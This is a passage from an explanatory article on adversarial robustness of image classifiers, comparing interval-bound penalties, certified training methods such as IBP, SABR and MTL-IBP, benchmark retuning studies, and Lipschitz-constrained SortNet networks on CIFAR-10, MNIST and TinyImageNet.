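ForwAbs depends on products of weights along each path through the network, so it stays at 1.6 under the rescaling of h2 that could lower the ReLU stability penalty without making the network more robust. In the team's experiments, ForwAbs reduced the IBP loss about as much as MTL-IBP did, while a strong ℓ1 penalty could not.

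ForwAbs is still only a rough substitute for the IBP loss, because it penalises wide intervals even when the worst case improves. For example, raising the first ReLU's outgoing weight from 1 to 1.1 improves IBP's lower limit on the margin from −0.2 to −0.14, but it also raises the ForwAbs penalty to 1.68.

### Preventing the collapse

De Palma and colleagues first added the penalties to plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, training the 18-layer residual network for 30 passes through the data. Without a penalty, robustness collapsed about halfway through training at a radius of 8/255 and by the third pass at 24/255. Exp-IBP, MTL-IBP and ForwAbs all prevented the collapse at both radii. The team looked for successful settings on the test images, so the results show that the penalties can work but don't show how reliably they do.

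They also tested whether the interval bounds had prevented collapse in the expressive-loss experiments of 2023. Without the bounds, training with the same one-step attack gave 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack on both MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 94.02% and 36.50% for the best published networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one-step training without the bounds did not collapse and reached 74.46%, compared with 69.33% for the best published network. The bounds can therefore reduce robustness to attacks when there is no collapse to prevent.

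The main experiments used N-FGSM as the attack. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 after 30 passes, averaged over five runs:

| Network | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | Five-step PGD | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual | 13.67% | 12.92% | 12.39% | 15.83% |
| Seven-layer convolutional | 14.50% | 14.98% | 13.29% | 16.03% |
| Five-layer convolutional | 15.26% | 14.36% | 12.94% | 15.28% |

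Both methods beat five-step PGD on average, although on the residual network the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Exp-IBP matched ten-step PGD on the smallest network. N-FGSM did not collapse on that network, so the gain over N-FGSM must come from something other than preventing collapse.

Exp-IBP took slightly less time than five-step PGD, and ForwAbs took slightly longer than N-FGSM. Ten-step PGD took almost twice as long as five-step PGD.

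Shallower networks probably suit these methods because interval bounds grow with depth. The untrained five-layer network had an IBP loss of 11,000, about a trillionth of the residual network's, so training had to change it much less to tighten the bounds.

### Pure IBP against ten-step PGD

The penalties did better still with a long schedule from certified training, which takes 160 passes and raises the radius gradually during the first half. The team trained the seven-layer network five times with each method, this time including IBP with no attack at all. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

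| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 77.28% / 37.76% | 62.38% / 7.13% | 57.46% / 0.23% | 29.07% / 0.02% |
| Five-step PGD | 79.81% / 37.32% | 64.07% / 18.19% | 49.31% / 11.47% | 28.53% / 5.52% |
| Ten-step PGD | 77.07% / 40.14% | 58.44% / 21.13% | 39.99% / 15.14% | 23.56% / 6.15% |
| ForwAbs | 74.26% / 37.92% | 46.54% / 17.61% | 30.15% / 14.39% | 16.85% / 4.31% |
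| Exp-IBP | 76.30% / 38.44% | 31.30% / 20.72% | 23.03% / 14.79% | 6.85% / 3.25% |
| IBP | 39.37% / 29.43% | 31.65% / 21.72% | 23.51% / 16.73% | 7.29% / 3.78% |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP training gave 1.6 points higher accuracy under AutoAttack than ten-step PGD training, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. At 16/255, the lead was only 0.6 points and the intervals overlap. IBP bounds also certified 16.56% of images for the IBP-trained network at 24/255, so almost all of that network's measured robustness was provable. The same method certified no images for the PGD-trained networks.

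However, standard accuracy was 16 points lower than with ten-step PGD. The IBP loss at 24/255 ended at 2.22, close to the loss of ln 10, or 2.30, for a network that gives all ten classes equal scores. Training had therefore tightened the bounds partly by making the scores nearly constant.

Exp-IBP also helps when training uses a multi-step attack. With five-step PGD in place of N-FGSM, it reached 16.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 24/255, compared with 11.47% for five-step PGD alone.

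### Where PGD remains better

Ten-step PGD was still ahead on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and multi-step PGD was clearly ahead on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, the penalties also prevented collapse in the residual network, but they reduced its average robustness at radii below 24/255. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the network may lack the capacity to combine tight bounds with robustness on a harder task. ELLE did much better on CIFAR-100, although Exp-IBP and ForwAbs matched or beat it on CIFAR-10 from 20/255 upwards.

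On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, N-FGSM did not collapse in the residual network. ForwAbs improved it slightly, while MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255.

Some of the losses at smaller radii came from reusing coefficients tuned at the largest radius. The best values also varied enormously. For ForwAbs on CIFAR-10, they ranged from about 10^−24 for the residual network to 10^−8 for the five-layer one.

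Early stopping is a simpler alternative. For the residual network on CIFAR-10 at 20/255, it raised N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack from 10.34% to 12.80%, still below the 15.88% that Exp-IBP reached without early stopping. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, it raised N-FGSM's accuracy to 4.34%, slightly above both Exp-IBP and ForwAbs.

### Rival remedies in 2025 and 2026

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than 20 methods with the same network, schedule and data. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs:

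| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

LIET, which Pan and Yao helped develop, removes label information that one-step attacks can leak into training. It came within half a point of PGD training in little more than a third of the time. ELLE's results had a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, which suggests that one run failed. Its average accuracy under ten-step PGD was still 50.74%, so that attack mostly did not detect the failure.

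Other remedies change the attack's step. *SORA* (2026) describes several methods that adapt the step size, including one that sets each image's step size using the similarity between the starting noise and the gradient. The adaptive method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) takes 2% more time than FGSM. With a noisy start and a consistency term, it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

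*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. During one FGSM collapse, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy with the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so minimising that loss put little pressure on the weights to return to the average.

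Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this reset and none of four collapsed with it, but four runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to 53% with the reset. The reset works only if the training method keeps the averaged weights robust. It failed with plain FGSM because the averaged weights eventually drifted too.

Pan and Yao did not include Exp-IBP or ForwAbs, and as of late 2026 no one seems to have independently replicated their results. The benchmark and the reset experiments used a radius of 8/255, where ForwAbs had added only 0.2 points to N-FGSM. It is still unknown whether resetting the weights would also work at 24/255, where the bound penalties helped most.

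## What fair comparisons show

Papers on certified training usually copy older methods' results from earlier papers, because retraining and verifying every rival takes too much computing time. The older networks were often tuned less carefully and checked with weaker verifiers, which can make a new method's lead look larger than it is. Two teams have retrained the main methods under equal conditions to find out how much of the lead remains.

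### One network and one verifier

For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues put six certified training methods into one software library. Every method used the same seven-layer convolutional network, the initialisation and warm-up regularisers of Shi and colleagues, and the same branch-and-bound verifier. Mao's team tuned each method systematically and adjusted the ℓ1 penalty until training and validation accuracy roughly matched.

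CTBENCH also fixes a flaw in how some earlier code handled batch normalisation. The averages used for normalisation changed between the attack and the loss calculation, so the two steps used slightly different networks. CTBENCH sets the averages once per batch.

Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
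|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87% / 98.26% | 98.54% / 93.80% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94% / 98.21% | 98.48% / 93.90% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 99.08% / 98.40% | 98.66% / 93.68% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS | 99.16% / 98.52% | 98.56% / 93.95% | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
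| STAPS | 99.11% / 98.47% | 98.74% / 93.64% | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18% / 98.37% | 98.74% / 93.90% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

At large radii, the newer methods' lead in certified accuracy almost disappears. In the original papers, the best of them beat IBP by 0.52 points on MNIST at 0.3 and by 0.47 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In CTBENCH, the leads are 0.15 and 0.13 points. Most of the lead remains at small radii, where it fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 8.2 to 7.9 points on TinyImageNet.

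Tuning every method equally, however, does not necessarily mean that each is tuned well. SABR certified only 20.96% of TinyImageNet images in CTBENCH, although De Palma and colleagues had already reached 25.85% with a smaller box. Some gains in certified accuracy also came with lower standard accuracy. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 1.2 points higher than originally reported, but its standard accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

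### What the certified networks have in common

Mao and colleagues also counted how many neurons in the trained networks switched across 50 noisy copies of each image, because every ReLU that switches within the perturbation ball adds a kink to the loss surface. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many switching neurons as EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training. A smoother loss is easier to attack, which helps explain why most combined methods can train with a one-step attack.

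The networks also fail on many of the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, each of the six methods left between 605 and 636 of the 10,000 test images uncertified, and 452 images were left uncertified by all six. If the failures were independent, there would be practically no such images. Some images therefore seem inherently hard to certify, and the team suggests ordering the training examples by difficulty.

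On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP did but had higher standard and certified accuracy, even though Shi and colleagues had treated inactive neurons as a defect of IBP training. At 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than IBP did. A good method may therefore need to keep neurons active only when the task requires them. None of the certified methods did this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

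### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A single result per method can mislead, because every method can trade some standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's whole Pareto front, the set of settings where neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other.

Their search tunes everything together, including the learning rate, schedule, attack, training radius and mixing coefficient:

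1. It trains a network and estimates its certified accuracy with fast, incomplete verifiers.
2. It fits a statistical model to each of the two accuracies, which predicts the results of untried settings and how uncertain those predictions are.
3. It picks the setting that should most enlarge the area under the trade-off curve, and repeats.

For example, suppose the two best settings so far are one with 80% standard and 64% certified accuracy, and another with 82% standard and 62% certified accuracy. A new setting with 81% standard and 63% certified accuracy would fill a small part of the corner between them. One with 82% standard and 64% certified accuracy would fill the whole corner and replace both.

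The team ran 100 trials with each of three random seeds and merged the curves. They ran a complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after that, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Where a curve had more than five settings, they grouped near-duplicates and verified one from each group.

The fast estimate tries IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN, using each later method only on images that are still unproved. For networks on the final curves, its rank correlation with the complete verifier's results averaged 0.76. The correlation was at least 0.84 for every method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 0.39 for SABR on TinyImageNet. The networks in these last two cases depend heavily on branch and bound, so the search may have missed some of their best settings.

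### No method wins everywhere

Kaulen and colleagues list two settings per method for comparison with earlier papers. This table gives the one with the higher certified accuracy:

| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52% / 94.00% | 97.94% / 93.25% | 98.75% / 93.55% | 98.66% / 93.73% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18% / 55.99% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 80.15% / 64.44% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
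| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98% / 35.35% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12% / 21.60% | 30.82% / 22.20% | 40.61% / 28.86% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At small radii, SABR does better where standard accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP does better where certified accuracy is high. The difference is clearest on TinyImageNet, where another SABR setting reached 42.10% standard and 27.42% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy, so MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is tiny. Retraining settings with three seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points.

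At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined curve. The team concludes that IBP and CROWN-IBP are best at high standard accuracy and the newer methods are best at high certified accuracy. But IBP has the highest certified accuracy in the table, so this ranking probably means little.

CROWN-IBP, from 2019, is the biggest surprise. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its published certified accuracy was 9.3 points below MTL-IBP's, but after retuning the gap was only 3.6 points. A stronger verifier accounts for part of the change. Later researchers had also dropped the gradual transition from the ordinary loss, and restoring it accounts for another part.

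Retuning can matter as much as a new loss. The retuned SABR network, with 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy, performs about as well as De Palma's distilled CC-Dist network, with 81.55% and 64.60%. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP had 2.8 points higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist but four points lower standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues did not tune the distillation methods, which might improve by a similar amount.

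Even these curves overstate performance, because the team followed the common practice of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, the curves were almost always worse. Training on less data may explain some of the drop.

Verifying MTL-IBP's networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing the curve, so comparisons between methods may not need such long time limits.

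### The methods side by side

The next table combines results from several studies. Unless marked otherwise, each row describes a seven-layer convolutional network trained only on the dataset's own images.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Standard | Empirical | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% (10 images) |
| | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| | Combined: TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
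| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% (500 images) |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| | Combined: CC-Dist | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% (500 images) |
| | Adversarial training, transformer, synthetic images | 95.76% | 74.97% | not tested |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| | Combined: CC-Dist | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
| | SortNet, six fully connected layers | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% |
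| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% (500 images) |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |
| | Combined: CC-Dist | 43.78% | 32.30% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | PGD | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% (500 images) |
| | IBP, older network from 2018 | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |
| | Combined: CC-Dist | 28.17% | 17.87% | 13.96% |

The empirical figures come from attacks of different strengths. Those for PGD training, the transformer and CC-Dist come from AutoAttack. For TAPS and most of the IBP rows, Mao and colleagues combined PGD with the verifier's search for counterexamples. The figures for SortNet and the 2018 network come from PGD alone.

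The combined rows mostly use CC-Dist because De Palma measured all three accuracies for it. Other combined methods have slightly higher certified accuracy. AD-CERT reached 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, and the retuned MTL-IBP reached 30.67% on TinyImageNet.

### Why small radii gained more

CC-Dist gains more at small radii partly because there is more room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, the PGD network's empirical accuracy is 17 points above the IBP network's certified accuracy at 2/255, but only six points above it at 8/255. The size of this gap cannot be the whole explanation, because CC-Dist closes half of it at 2/255 and only about 4% of it at 8/255.

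Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues measured propagation tightness, which is close to 1 when IBP's bounds are nearly exact. At small radii, the methods with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to zero for the best networks. These methods did little to tighten the interval bounds because branch and bound could certify the networks even when those bounds were loose.

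At large radii, where branch and bound is less effective, all the methods have to behave more like IBP. Tightness also correlates less clearly with certified accuracy, so weaker regularisation no longer reliably helps.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

SortNet avoids the problem of loose bounds by limiting how quickly its scores can change. A network is 1-Lipschitz for the ℓ∞ ball if changing every input coordinate by at most ε changes each score by at most ε. The correct score can then fall by ε while a rival rises by ε, so the margin anywhere in the ball is at least

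z − 2ε.

The prediction is therefore provably constant up to a radius of z/2, where z is the smallest margin at the original input. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee uses the same reasoning, but here the network's design fixes the slope limit in advance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a proof needs only one forward pass. Multiplying the slope limits of an ordinary network's layers also gives a valid bound, but it is usually far too pessimistic.

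Limiting the weights of an ordinary network restricts what it can compute. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), which introduced SortNet, proves that such networks can't even approximate some simple logical functions. A SortNet neuron instead adds an offset to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them, and computes a weighted sum:

output = Σ w_i · (i-th largest value), with Σ |w_i| ≤ 1.

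Sorting is safe because no ranked value can move further than the largest change in any input, but it is slow, so training avoids it. With weights (1 − ρ)·ρ^(i−1), the neuron can instead drop each value with probability ρ and output the largest one left, which on average equals the weighted sum. For the values 0.6 and 0.4 with ρ = 0.5, that average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is almost five points higher than CC-Dist's, and their standard accuracy is about the same. Its certified accuracy is only 1.2 points below the PGD network's accuracy under AutoAttack. Certifying the whole test set took eight seconds. Adding generated training images raised certified accuracy to 41.78%, according to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023).

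De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius. At 2/255, however, SortNet's best certified accuracy is 56.94%, almost eight points below CC-Dist's. Its fully connected layers may suit images less well than convolutions do. An obvious next experiment is to distil a PGD-trained teacher into a Lipschitz-constrained student, which De Palma leaves to future work.

### Whether proofs are worth their cost

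The main argument for relying on attacks is accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet misclassifies 45% of these images and the seven-layer PGD network misclassifies 22%. Adversarial training with a larger network and synthetic images reduces that error rate to about 4%. In most applications, ordinary mistakes are probably far more common than attacks. Stronger attacks since 2017 have also lowered the measured robustness of PGD-trained networks by only a few percentage points.

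Brau and colleagues reply that testing against known attacks gives no information about perturbations that nobody has tried. Many defences looked robust until someone improved the attack. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification ends the contest between attacks and defences, and that resisting small perturbations is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. It also suggests that the trade-off between accuracy, robustness and provability may not be fundamental. In practice the trade-off has shrunk at small radii but is still large.

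Certified accuracy is measured on a labelled test set. For a new input, a certificate shows only that nearby inputs get the same prediction, which may be wrong. Even this requires running the verifier on each new input. A Lipschitz-constrained network can be certified on an input in one pass, but De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow for real-time use. For most combined methods, proofs are therefore mainly a way to test a network before deployment.

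In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that describing robustness as "guaranteed" can create security risks if users expect more than the certificates provide. They also say practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes.

Software errors can also undermine the guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier that reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust, even though attacks succeeded within the certified radius. One common source of such errors is a method that approaches a layer's maximum slope from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too low and the certified radius is too large.

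Proving robustness seems most worthwhile when a single successful attack would do serious damage and the perturbation ball realistically describes what an attacker can do. When accuracy on unperturbed inputs matters more, adversarial training with strong testing is currently the better choice.

### Limits of size and perturbation type

The combined methods have worked only on fairly small images and networks. Kaulen and colleagues tried wider and deeper networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and a wider seven-layer network gave very strong results. They verified these networks with a shorter time limit, which may have disadvantaged the larger ones.

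Lipschitz-constrained networks can be much larger. LipNeXt, one of the designs that Brau and colleagues describe, scales to a billion parameters. But most of this work uses Euclidean distance, so its guarantees cover only a tiny ℓ∞ ball. A common Euclidean radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255. An image has 3,072 coordinates, so the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the Euclidean ball has a radius of 36/(255 · √3,072), or about 0.65/255.

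Transformers are another obstacle to certification because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks. This leaves a gap between certification and adversarial training, since the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is a transformer.

A certificate for one ball does not cover rotations, larger changes confined to a patch, or images unlike the training data, though certified training sometimes helps with other changes. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of image corruption absent from training. Certified training greatly improved accuracy on some and greatly reduced it on others, such as changes in brightness.
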